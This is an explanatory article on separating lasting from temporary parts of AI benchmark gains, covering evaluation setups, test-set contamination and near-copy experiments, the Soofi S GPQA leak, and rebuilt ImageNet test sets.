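# Separating lasting from temporary parts of AI benchmark gains

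## What a benchmark gain can consist of

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on it and report the share of questions the model got right, and readers usually take a higher share for the next model as a sign of progress. MMLU, one of the best-known benchmarks, has 14,042 college-level multiple-choice questions. GPQA Diamond has 198 difficult science questions with four options each. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI has stopped reporting, has 500 programming problems, and a model solves one by changing a piece of software so that it passes a set of tests.

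Benchmark scores used to be a fairly safe measure of progress. In 2012 an eight-layer neural network beat other programs at classifying images in the ImageNet benchmark and set off a revolution in the field, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Moritz Hardt's *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) describes the method of that period, which was to split the data into a training set and a test set, let competitors do anything they liked with the training set, and rank their models on the test set. Today's language models instead train on a large part of the internet, and evaluators neither know nor control what that training data contains. The models also answer through layers of software that differ between evaluators. A ten-point gain can therefore have several causes,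 and part of it may disappear on the next test.

### A score belongs to a whole setup

A model can be scored only after someone chooses a prompt, the text that gives the model the question and instructions on how to answer it. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently, compares four popular software packages for GPQA Diamond. Each package puts its own instructions around the same questions, and the default "temperature", which controls how random the model's choice of words is, ranges from 0 in one package to 1 in another.

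For longer tasks the evaluator also needs a scaffold, or harness, which is the software that turns a model into an agent by managing its tools, memory, prompts, retries and stopping rules. The inference budget limits the tokens (fragments of words), attempts, time or money the model may use on a question. A grader then turns the output into a mark. It may be a search for the letter "C" in the last line, a suite of software tests, or a second language model acting as judge. These choices alone can decide the result. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that a token limit can cut off a valid response before it reaches the answer, and that two programs for extracting answers can give different marks to identical text.

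So the score is a function of at least six things:

$$S = f(M, Q, P, H, C, G)$$

Here $M$ is the model, $Q$ the questions, $P$ the prompt, $H$ the scaffold, $C$ the inference budget and $G$ the grader. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a shorter version with only the model and the harness, $B(M, H)$. The same model can have two different scores that are both correct, because each describes a different setup. In one of the paper's examples, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solves 45.9% of the programming tasks in SWE-bench Pro under a standardized scaffold called SEAL and 55.4% under the company's own Claude Code.

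Even six letters don't give every factor its own symbol. $M$ also has to cover how a company serves the model. According to Epoch AI, the developer MiniMax reported a difference of 23 percentage points on one agent benchmark between its own programming interface and the standard one. $H$ also has to cover the machine the benchmark runs on. Anthropic found that under strict memory limits, a momentary spike in memory use can end a run that would otherwise have succeeded.

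A benchmark gain is the difference between two such setups:

$$\Delta = f(M_1, Q_1, P_1, H_1, C_1, G_1) - f(M_0, Q_0, P_0, H_0, C_0, G_0)$$

The model can account for the whole difference (chance aside) only if the last five ingredients match. Even then, $M_1$ may score higher because it reasons better than $M_0$ or because its training data contained the questions.

Evaluators often change $P$, $H$ and $C$ on purpose for elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has through prompts, tools or light training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists techniques such as giving the model a command line or generating several answers and keeping the best. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns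 that too little elicitation hides abilities, while tuning a setup on the questions used for the final score overfits. It recommends setting aside 20–30% of the questions, as a rule of thumb, and not using them until the tuning is finished.

### Where a gain can come from

Cleaner benchmarks, better prompting, stronger scaffolds and updated graders can all lift a reported score, as Afridi, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *From GPT-3 to GPT-5*, observe in their review of OpenAI's models. With the changes inside the model added, the list looks like this:

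- Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. A web page with the answer key ends up in the training text and the model reproduces the key. Presence alone proves little, since a model can meet a question in training and answer no differently afterward; *LeakScale* (2026) therefore treats exposure as an intervention and measures how far it moves the score.
- Task practice. A developer writes thousands of new four-option science questions and trains the model on them. Hardt's comparison is with a weaker student who crammed harder for the exam.
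- A better prompt. The new prompt asks for the letter on the last line, and the grader now finds answers it used to miss.
- A larger inference budget. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering tasks by about 25%.
- A better scaffold, as when Claude Opus 4.5 moved from SEAL to Claude Code.
- Chance. Epoch AI ran one model on GPQA Diamond with different prompts and temperatures and got averages from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions those differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much.
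- Faulty grading. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a grader that checked the shape of the output and gave a fabricated set of records as high a score as the correct one.
- Greater general ability. The new model reasons better and also improves on tests for which nobody prepared it.

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, write a score as $s = q + \xi + \epsilon/B$, where $q$ is the model's true quality, $\xi$ a systematic bias such as contamination, $\epsilon$ random noise, and $B$ the benchmark's power to tell current models apart. Any bias that two models share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If leaked questions inflate both scores by five points, for example, the gain is unaffected. But a gain on a much cleaner benchmark can mislead if only the newer model was trained for that benchmark.

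### What a gain carries over to

Whether a gain lasts is something one can put a number on. The carry-over ratio is the gain on a later or different measure divided by the gain on the original benchmark:

$$r = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{original}}}$$

Suppose a new model raises the score on a public benchmark from 80% to 95%, and on newly written questions of the same kind from 60% to 70%. The ratio of the new-question gain to the public benchmark gain is 10/15, or 0.67. When the public benchmark gain is small, noise in that gain can double or halve the ratio. The ratio also means little unless the target is specified, and people tend to confuse four different targets.

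A gain on a benchmark can extend beyond its exact questions, and the closest step beyond them is to new questions of the same kind. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the exact questions in the set, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance across all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

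A gain can also be tested on related benchmarks, which measure the same skill with different material. Hardt reports that when researchers retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on ImageNot, a deliberately different dataset, the designs ranked in the same order, although absolute accuracies generally do not replicate even between similar datasets. A model can therefore stay ahead of its rivals on a related benchmark even if its lead in points changes.

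Another question is whether a gain carries over to later models. A technique that adds eight points to this year's model may add more or fewer to next year's. The last is whether it carries over to real work. Evaluators use the term "external validity" for whether results under test conditions hold in actual use.

A gain can last in one of these senses but not in another. A memorized answer key doesn't help on fresh questions, yet it may keep raising scores on the old benchmark for every later model that trains on the same web pages. Task practice may help a lot on fresh questions in the same format but hardly at all on a related benchmark in a different one. A gain from a bigger inference budget may hold on fresh questions but not carry over to real work if customers won't pay for 50 million tokens per task.

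Epoch AI notes that prompt wording now typically has a small effect on simple benchmarks for models that reason before answering, though the effect used to be larger. A plausible reason is that these models already do by default what users once had to request in a good prompt. If so, the carry-over ratio of the prompt trick has fallen toward zero, but the performance gain it produced remains. A forecaster should keep that gain in the baseline and not add it a second time.

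### Why the parts need not add up

It would be convenient if a gain of 25 points split into, say, 10 from the model and 15 from the budget. Often no such split exists. Take invented scores for two models at two budgets:

| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40% | 45% |
| New model | 50% | 65% |

The gain from the top left to the bottom right is 25 points. The model accounts for 10 of them if it is changed first and 20 if it is changed second, which leaves 15 or 5 for the budget. The 10-point difference comes from combining the two changes, because the new model makes better use of extra tokens. Six ingredients can be changed in 720 orders. Averaging over those orders gives a single answer, but the choice to average is a convention.

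The invented numbers follow a real pattern. AISI found that newer models gain more from additional compute than older ones do. Zhang and colleagues expect the same kind of interaction between models and scaffolds. For example, they expect a scaffold that makes the model check its own work to help an overconfident model more than a cautious one. They therefore split the variance of scores into parts for the model, the harness and the interaction between them.

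### Percentage points near the ceiling

Percentage points also measure improvement unevenly, because a score cannot pass 100%. As a model improves steadily, its score on a given benchmark tends to follow an S-shaped curve, steep in the middle and flat at both ends, so a large improvement at either end changes the score very little. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) fits such a curve to compare models across many benchmarks.

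The logit scale stretches the ends back out. It replaces a score $p$ with the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer:

$$\text{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Going from 50% to 51% raises the logit from 0 to 0.04. Going from 94% to 95% raises it from 2.75 to 2.94, a gain of 0.19, which is nearly five times as large. The second step also removes a larger share of the errors, one in six rather than one in fifty.

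On this scale, the ratio in the carry-over example above falls from 0.67 to 0.28, because the rise from 80% to 95% is 1.56 logits and the rise from 60% to 70% is 0.44. Whether parts add up can also depend on the scale. Zhang and colleagues cite a change of scaffold that took Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% on a coding benchmark and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both models lost 34 points, so model and scaffold do not appear to interact when the loss is measured in points, but the odds of success fell by a factor of 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 6.2 for GPT-5.

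The logit scale is undefined at 0% and 100%, and near the top it magnifies small measurement errors. *A benchmark is a sensor* gives a toy calculation in which a score of 95% on a hard mathematics benchmark measures a model's general capability about five times less precisely than a score of 50%. Faulty questions also lower the highest attainable score. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the main tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, at 43%, so a raw score of 50% is about 88% of what was attainable. Epoch AI rescales the scores in its own index to account for known errors and lucky guesses.

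There is also no single correct scale for measuring progress. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gives the example of chess, where it is unclear whether progress is best described as exponential or linear. The choice of scale depends partly on the use. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, observes that where reliability matters most, the last five points before 100% can be worth much more than five points gained in the forties. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that strong and weak models can converge in accuracy while their errors diverge when measured in orders of magnitude. Any carry-over ratio should therefore be reported with its scale.

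### Why forecasters need the split

A forecaster who extends a line through past scores assumes that whatever raised them will keep raising them. If 12 of last year's 20 points came from leaked questions and a one-time change of scaffold, that assumption is wrong, and the forecaster mistakes temporary gains for lasting ones. Esposito and Zhang describe this error in the case of contamination, where the apparent rate of progress on the benchmark no longer matches progress in the underlying skill.

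Suspicion of benchmarks can also lead people to discount real progress. They may dismiss every scaffold gain as a trick, although users get the scaffold too, or read a slow rise from 94% to 95% as stagnation. Blanket distrust of developers' numbers isn't well supported either. When Epoch AI compared self-reported GPQA scores with its own runs, most agreed closely. This is evidence against inflated reporting, but not against contamination, since both used the same questions. Token budgets set too low can hide progress as well. AISI tracks how long a cybersecurity task, in human working time, a model can complete with 80% reliability. For models released over the past year, the frontier trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens per task than with 2.5 million, so a forecast based only on the lower budget would have underestimated the rate of progress.

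## Test questions and near-copies in training data

Contamination is the cause of benchmark gains that researchers can study most directly, because they can deliberately add test questions to training data and measure how the score changes. Outside the laboratory, contamination is usually accidental and can happen at any stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of text, much of it from the web. Fine-tuning then trains the model on a far smaller set of worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the developer gives the model problems and rewards correct answers.

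### How the questions get in

Test questions get into pretraining data through ordinary web pages. Someone posts benchmark questions with their answers, and a crawler collects the page. *Gaperon* (2025), a report on a suite of English-French models, describes a website with question-answer pairs from MMLU. Its content is in DCLM, a public web dataset that developers used to pretrain the OLMo-2 models. Developers filter web text for quality, but some of the filters examined in *Gaperon* raised the share of leaked questions, plausibly because a tidy exam question with its answer looks like good educational text.

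The share of contaminated entries differs a lot between benchmarks. An online tracker, *Benchmark Contamination Monitoring System*, flags 28.4% of MMLU's entries as contaminated in the training dataset DCLM, and between 9% and 13.5% in each of six web crawls from 2025. In DCLM, the figure is 16.2% for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and zero for GPQA.

GPQA got into one model's training data by another route, a misleading default label. Late in pretraining, developers often add exam-style questions so that the model learns the format, and many benchmarks come with a training set for this purpose. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) describe building QA-base, a collection of questions reworded from the training sets of 25 benchmarks. GPQA has only test questions, but the hosting site Hugging Face labels them "train"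 by default. The team's software chose data by label, so it included GPQA's test questions.

Reinforcement learning needs problems with checkable answers, and benchmarks contain many of them. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose data is public. They found at least 49.5% of the test questions from ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark, word for word in the reinforcement learning data. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic scores and has since fixed the error.

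Developers also use language models to rewrite and translate training text in bulk. This can turn one leaked question into many variants that share few words with the original, or none if they are translated. QA-base, for instance, contained German machine translations of GPQA questions.

### What copies do to a score

Developers have often estimated the effect of contamination by comparing a model's scores on questions that overlap with its training data and questions that don't. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) cites Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, which put the possible gain at up to 8 points on PiQA and 14 on HellaSwag, both common-sense benchmarks. But the overlapping questions may simply be easier. To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers have to choose which questions the model sees during training.

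In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on web text mixed with copies of the test set from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. The test set has 5,000 problems and, with solutions, comes to about 1.4 million tokens. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio Google DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study recommended for a fixed compute budget. The number of copies ranged from zero to 3,162, and the researchers trained a separate model for each combination of size and number of copies.

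Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models that had never seen it. At around 100 copies, scores rose sharply to the maximum. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2% of the training tokens. The same number of copies raised scores more in larger models.

The score hides an effect that starts much earlier. The researchers also measured the loss on the reference solutions, which is lower the more probability a model gives to the correct text. They fitted the usual scaling formula to it:

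$$\mathcal{L}(C,R) = E(R) + C_0(R)\cdot C^{-\alpha(R)}$$

Here $C$ is the training compute, $R$ is the number of copies, and $C_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted constants that set how fast the loss falls with compute. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. It was 3.594 without copies and 0.035 with 316 copies. With a single copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, which no amount of training without copies could achieve if the formula holds. The formula may well not hold, because it was fitted to such small models. Still, the result means that one copy of a test can clearly lower the loss without noticeably raising the score.

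The models had learned the text of the solutions. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording but changed the numbers, no model scored above 0.04%. The carry-over ratio from the original problems to reworded ones was therefore about zero. Models this small can't solve competition mathematics, so they could answer the original problems only from memory.

### Temperature and solution length

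A memorized solution is useful only if the model can recite it to the end. Suppose it gets each token right with a probability of 99%. It then completes a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution 2% of the time. Real recitation goes better than this, because every correct token makes it clearer which solution the model is reciting. Schaeffer and colleagues found that for most of their models the loss on the token at position $t$ followed

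$$\mathcal{L}_t \approx E + A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

with $E$, $A$ and $\alpha$ fitted separately for each model and number of copies. If $E$ stays above zero, some risk of error remains at every token, and the chance of finishing falls exponentially with length. If $E$ is near zero and $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the risk shrinks so fast that its total stays finite, and the model can recite a solution of almost any length. If $E$ is near zero but $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the model can manage long stretches, though it eventually fails.

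Raising the sampling temperature lowers the effective value of $\alpha$. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. For the largest model with 316 copies, the same change removed about 45% of its accuracy on solutions of up to 100 tokens and nearly all of it on solutions of 400 tokens.

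Evaluators can easily check whether a contaminated score depends on recitation by raising the sampling temperature, which should make such a score drop sharply. A larger model may recite more reliably and so show a smaller drop. The check is also of little use for multiple-choice tests, where the memorized part can be a single letter.

### How later training wears the effect down

Bordt and colleagues divided multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks into groups and inserted each group into a single model's training data a different number of times, from 4 to 144. They held out another 10,000 questions and measured the effect of contamination as the difference in accuracy between the inserted and held-out questions. This takes less compute than training a separate model for each number of repetitions, which allowed them to test models with up to 1.6 billion parameters.

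With training text fixed at 7 billion tokens, four copies of a test question raised accuracy by 5 points in a model with 124 million parameters and by 20 points in one with 1.6 billion. The gain also grew with the number of copies, from 11 points with four copies to 51 points with 144 in a 350-million-parameter model.

Training on more text reduced the advantage from copied test questions. Twelve copies gave the smallest model an 18-point advantage when it trained on 40 tokens per parameter. At 300 tokens per parameter, the advantage was too small to tell apart from zero.

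To see why, the researchers inserted all the copies early, between 20 and 40 tokens per parameter, and then continued on clean text. The model still did better on every group of leaked questions at 60 tokens per parameter, but at 140 it did no better on any of them, including those it had seen 144 times. This effect, called forgetting, depends on new text. When the team instead repeated the same 100 million tokens, part of the advantage remained. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports a replication in another pretraining run, where the effect of leaked questions again faded.

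The team also tested a more realistic model, OLMo-7B, by inserting four copies of each of four benchmarks partway through its training. Accuracy rose by 17 points on average, but 87% of that gain had disappeared after 13% of the remaining training. No measurable gain remained on two of the benchmarks, and about 2 points remained on the other two.

Part of the mechanism is weight decay, a standard setting that shrinks all of a model's parameters slightly at every training step. The share of an update from step $a$ that survives directly in the parameters at a later step $b$ is

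$$s(a,b) = (1-\lambda\gamma_{a+1})\,(1-\lambda\gamma_{a+2})\cdots(1-\lambda\gamma_{b})$$

where $\gamma_i$ is the learning rate at step $i$ and $\lambda$ the weight decay. If each step removes 0.001%, for example, 37% of an update is left after 100,000 steps. In the team's tests on the small model, actual forgetting was faster than this formula implies. They therefore used the formula as a rough lower bound for larger training runs, and estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40% of its data and Llama 3 405B the first 10%. Nobody has checked this by experiment at that size.

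### Reconciling the two experiments

In one study, a single copy of a test pushed the loss below anything clean training could reach, while in the other, 144 copies had no detectable effect. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the difference to dose, the share of training tokens that comes from the test, which shrinks with extra training on fresh text. They checked this by training some of their models for up to 16 times as long. The extra text lowered the loss on MATH problems in clean or lightly contaminated models, but raised it in heavily contaminated ones because those models lost memorized solutions faster than they improved at mathematics.

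The type of test and the measure matter too. At 20 tokens per parameter, four copies raised the multiple-choice accuracy of the 350-million-parameter model in Bordt's experiment from 45% to 56%. At the same training length, ten copies of MATH barely moved the score of a model of nearly the same size. A slight preference for the right option is enough to gain a point on a multiple-choice test, whereas MATH requires a whole solution. Bordt's experiment is known for its results on forgetting, but it found the larger effect on scores at these low doses.

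Timing matters as well as dose. Bordt and colleagues found the largest effect for questions spread evenly through training, and the smallest for questions concentrated near the beginning. Most current models train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a test question on a few web pages early in pretraining probably adds little to their scores. The effect is more likely to last when questions appear in the data for fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, because those stages are short and come last, leaving little new text to weaken it.

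Fine-tuning can also remove contamination. Schaeffer and colleagues fine-tuned their models on MATH's official training set, which doesn't contain the test problems. This lowered the test loss in models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test and raised it in models trained on more. But on problems with changed numbers, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases. The benchmark alone would therefore have suggested that the contaminated models got worse, when they had become better at new problems and worse only on the test they had memorized.

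### Near-copies and the filters that miss them

Both experiments used exact copies, which developers know how to look for. Standard filters search for shared strings. OpenAI's filter for GPT-3 looked for any run of 13 words that a training document shared with a test question, and its filter for GPT-4 looked for a shared run of 50 characters, so a reworded question gets past both.

A near-copy, or semantic duplicate, is a training example worded differently from a test question but solved by the same method, so a model that learns it can solve the question. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data contains a function that does the same job with different code and variable names.

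Spiesberger and colleagues searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's data for such pairs, covering a random 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data. They used a model that turns texts into vectors, placing texts with similar meanings close together. For each question in MBPP and in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, they took candidates from the closest 0.1% of training examples. A language model then judged up to 100 candidates from each of five datasets, and a stronger model checked the pairs that the first had accepted.

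Every MBPP question had at least one near-copy, as did 76% of the CodeForces problems. The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds because, in a hand-labeled sample, the first judge missed 16.5% of the looser matches for MBPP and 30.4% for CodeForces. But the figures could also be too high. The judge accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that the researchers had rejected, and a single false match among up to 500 candidates is enough for a question to count as contaminated. The second check makes this less likely but can't rule it out. False matches hardly affect the MBPP figure, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were near-copies, but the CodeForces figure is less certain.

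The researchers then ran published filters on the near-copies they had found. The GPT-4 filter removed the most CodeForces pairs, 6.5%. Olmo 3's filter removed 5.8%, and the one Anthropic described for Claude Opus 4.5 removed 0.8%. No single filter removed more than 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. All the filters together caught 10.9% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.6% of the MBPP pairs. A developer's report that it removed test questions from its training data is therefore good evidence about exact copies but almost no evidence about near-copies.

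### Training on half a benchmark

Finding near-copies in training data doesn't show that they raise scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues tested their effect. They split three benchmarks in half and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact copies or artificial near-copies of one half, with worked answers from Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves. If the model only memorizes answers, it should improve only on the half it trained on. They also tested it on a control for each benchmark, meant to measure the same skill with other material: TrueDetective for MuSR (reasoning problems in story form), the science test ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval for MBPP (both short Python problems).

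| Training data | Before (%) | Trained half, after (%) | Other half, after (%) | Control, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR, exact copies | 66.0 | 87.9 | 87.3 | 28.3 → 27.7 |
| MuSR, near-copies | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3 → 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9 | 48.4 | 43.4 | 50.1 → 49.5 |
| ZebraLogic, near-copies | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1 → 49.3–50.7 |
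| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4 | 63.0 | 48.8 | 55.3 → 49.2 |
| MBPP, near-copies | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3 → 67.0 |

After training on half of the MuSR questions, the model improved by about 20 percentage points on both that half and the unseen half, a carry-over ratio of about 1. It must have learned something about how MuSR problems work, which is close to ordinary practice at the type of task. The carry-over ratio from MuSR to TrueDetective is about zero. The paper's term for this pattern is shallow generalization, meaning that the gain extends to unseen questions from the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Training on the corpus texts closest to MuSR that were not near-copies left accuracy between 65% and 69%, so a similar topic alone doesn't explain the gain. Claude's worked answers may explain some of it, since a better teacher model led to larger gains.

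Training on near-copies didn't improve accuracy on ZebraLogic. Those made by combining shuffling, substitution and rewording lowered accuracy on both halves of the benchmark by more than 8 points. The researchers suspect that these puzzles differed too much from the originals. ZebraLogic is also poorly suited to the experiment, because about half of it was already in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning data.

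The MBPP results go against the paper's main claim. Exact copies raised accuracy by almost 17 points on the trained half and by only 2 on the unseen half, which looks like memorization. Near-copies raised it by 9 points on the trained half, 7 on the unseen half and 12 on HumanEval. The carry-over ratio, which is the HumanEval gain divided by the gain on MBPP's unseen half, is therefore 1.6. The tests are small, and treating the before and after scores as independent, the 7-point gain is about one and a half times its standard error and the 12-point gain a little over twice. Even so, the result looks much more like a general improvement in writing short Python functions than like shallow generalization.

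The rise on HumanEval matters more than one exception out of three would suggest, because the other two controls were weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, and a model that can hardly do a test may not show a real improvement on it. ARC-Challenge asks science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice with logic puzzles to help with those. HumanEval was the only control that closely matched its benchmark and was within the model's abilities. The experiment provides strong evidence that near-copies can raise scores on unseen questions from the same benchmark. The evidence that the gain stops there is weak, as the researchers acknowledge when discussing the two controls that did not rise.

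The MuSR result also seems at odds with the earlier finding that memorized MATH solutions were useless on reworded problems, but Olmo 3 had much more to generalize from than the models in that finding. It has 7 billion parameters, solved two thirds of the MuSR problems beforehand, and trained on answers that set out the reasoning. The models that memorized MATH had at most 344 million parameters and no mathematical ability to build on.

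### A realistic dose

Fine-tuning only on copies exaggerates what happens in practice, so Spiesberger and colleagues estimated how often near-copies occur naturally. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of training examples were near-copies of a given MBPP question, which is roughly 4 in every 10,000 training examples overall. They then replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples with MuSR near-copies, four for each of 125 questions, and trained three base models on the mixture and on a clean version, for ten passes each.

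On the 125 questions without near-copies, the contaminated models finished ahead of the clean ones by 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. The two contaminated Qwen models already had a clear lead after five passes, while the contaminated Olmo 3 had none. Part of Olmo 3's final lead came from a drop in the clean model's score, from 57.4% to 51.0%. For the Qwen models, near-copies and exact copies raised scores on these questions by statistically indistinguishable amounts.

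The "natural" rate of near-copies comes from MBPP, whose exercises are common in programming tutorials, and it may not apply to other benchmarks. The researchers found no near-copies of MuSR, for example, in the data they searched. Applying the rate to all 125 questions at once also made near-copies 5% of the training set, and the model trained on each one ten times. The estimate of 10 to 11 points is reasonable for a benchmark of common exercises but probably too high for one of unusual problems, unless the developer has produced near-copies in bulk. The experiment also covers only fine-tuning, and the same share of near-copies may have a different effect in a long pretraining run.

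### GPQA questions in a released model

A German research consortium released Soofi S, the model trained on the faulty QA-base collection, in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026), it scored 9.6 points higher on GPQA Diamond than Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture. Outside readers then searched the published training data and found reworded GPQA questions in English and German, including some from the Diamond set. The consortium confirmed the finding and revised its report within two weeks of the release.

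QA-base made up about 0.05% of the data for the last main phase of training. During that phase, the model's score on GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3% to 43.4%, while its scores rose 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 points on the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Droste and colleagues were tracking these scores and saw no sudden jump on GPQA that would have made them suspicious. They conclude that such diluted rewordings inflate a score slowly, so the inflation looks just like real progress.

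The leaked questions probably contributed to the 11-point rise, but nobody knows by how much, because nobody has trained the same model without them. Soofi S led Nemotron by 9.6 points on GPQA Diamond but by only 1.1 on the science and mathematics part of MMLU, and it trailed by 0.2 on MMLU-Pro. That suggests the leak accounted for much of the GPQA lead. However, Soofi S was also 17 points better on a set of competition mathematics problems, and better mathematics could help with GPQA's physics questions. The GPQA lead is also only about twice its standard error, since the test has just 198 questions.

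Soofi S had no long stretch of clean training between the leaked questions and the checkpoint used for its reported scores. The questions came in the final main phase, and the consortium took the checkpoint at the end of that phase. If tokens per parameter were the only factor, the model should have forgotten the questions easily, because it trained on about 840 tokens per parameter, some 40 times the Chinchilla ratio.

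The consortium removed GPQA from its results and recalculated the averages for all the models in the comparison. It also found three more benchmarks with the same labeling problem, though it had not reported scores on those. The Decoder adds that a company in the consortium tested the model on withheld questions and confirmed the results, which supports the model's general standing but not its GPQA score. For future models, the team will check every dataset against a list based on the benchmark's original publication, and will screen the training data for word sequences shared with its tests. The list addresses the cause of the problem, but the screen would probably have missed most of the reworded questions, judging by how poorly such filters caught near-copies in Olmo 3's data.

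Outsiders could find the leak only because the consortium had published its data. Most developers don't publish theirs, so outsiders have to test those models indirectly, such as by comparing scores on public and newly written questions. Finding a leak in an open model therefore doesn't show that open models are more contaminated than closed ones.

### Whether useful training should count against a score

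Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own work. Developers may not need a model that handles unfamiliar tasks if they can include all the common tasks in the training data. A model that has learned from many tutorials how to flatten a nested list can also do it for its users. Deleting those tutorials would make MBPP a cleaner test but leave the model worse at programming. The rise in HumanEval scores fits this view.

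The researchers accept the point but argue that developers should disclose when they work this way, because readers assume a test score measures performance on material the model hasn't trained on. They add that filling in between known examples, however well a model does it, may not be the same in practice as handling problems unlike any of them.

The reply also works better for some kinds of contamination than for others. A memorized MATH solution is useless once the problem's numbers change. Skill at MuSR problems may be real, but few people need MuSR problems solved. Short programming exercises, by contrast, resemble work that people do every day. A forecaster can reasonably expect gains from near-copies to last on tasks that are common both in training data and in use. Those gains are a poor guide to performance on tasks that are rare in the training data, where the forecaster needs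 other evidence.

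## Comparing public questions with fresh ones

Outsiders can't search training data that a developer keeps to itself, but they can write new questions. Fresh questions follow the same recipe as a benchmark's, and the model cannot have seen them. If a model scores 90% on the public questions and 80% on fresh ones, leaked questions may explain the ten-point gap, or the new questions may simply be harder. Models that had no chance to see either set help to separate the two. If those models lose seven points on the new questions, difficulty accounts for seven of the ten points and the estimated inflation is three:

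$$\text{inflation} = (S_{\text{public}} - S_{\text{fresh}}) - d$$

Here $d$ is the drop due to difficulty alone. Estimating $d$ takes most of the work, because even a careful copy of a benchmark tends to differ in difficulty from the original.

### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By 2019, researchers had been tuning image classifiers against the same ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images for almost ten years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for both in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). For ImageNet, they went back to the photo site Flickr for pictures from a similar period and paid online workers to check the labels under the original instructions. The new sets had 10,000 images for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

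Every model did worse on the new images, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. The researchers split a model's change in error rate into three parts:

$$L_S - L_{S'} = (L_S - L_D) + (L_D - L_{D'}) + (L_{D'} - L_{S'})$$

$L_S$ and $L_{S'}$ are the error rates on the old and new test sets, and $L_D$ and $L_{D'}$ are the error rates the model would have on unlimited images from the old and new collection processes. The first bracket measures the effect of tuning to the particular test images, the second measures the difference in difficulty, and the third is sampling error. With 10,000 images, sampling error is about one point at most, so the drop had to come from tuning or difficulty.

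A single model can't show which of the two it was, but a series of models can. Later models came out of more rounds of tuning, so if tuning were to blame, they should have lost more. They lost fewer points. AlexNet, the eight-layer network of 2012, dropped by 12.5 points and the best model by 10.7. The rankings also held up well, with the top model on the old ImageNet images coming third on the new ones and the fourth coming first. Across all the ImageNet models, the new accuracy followed a straight line:

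$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

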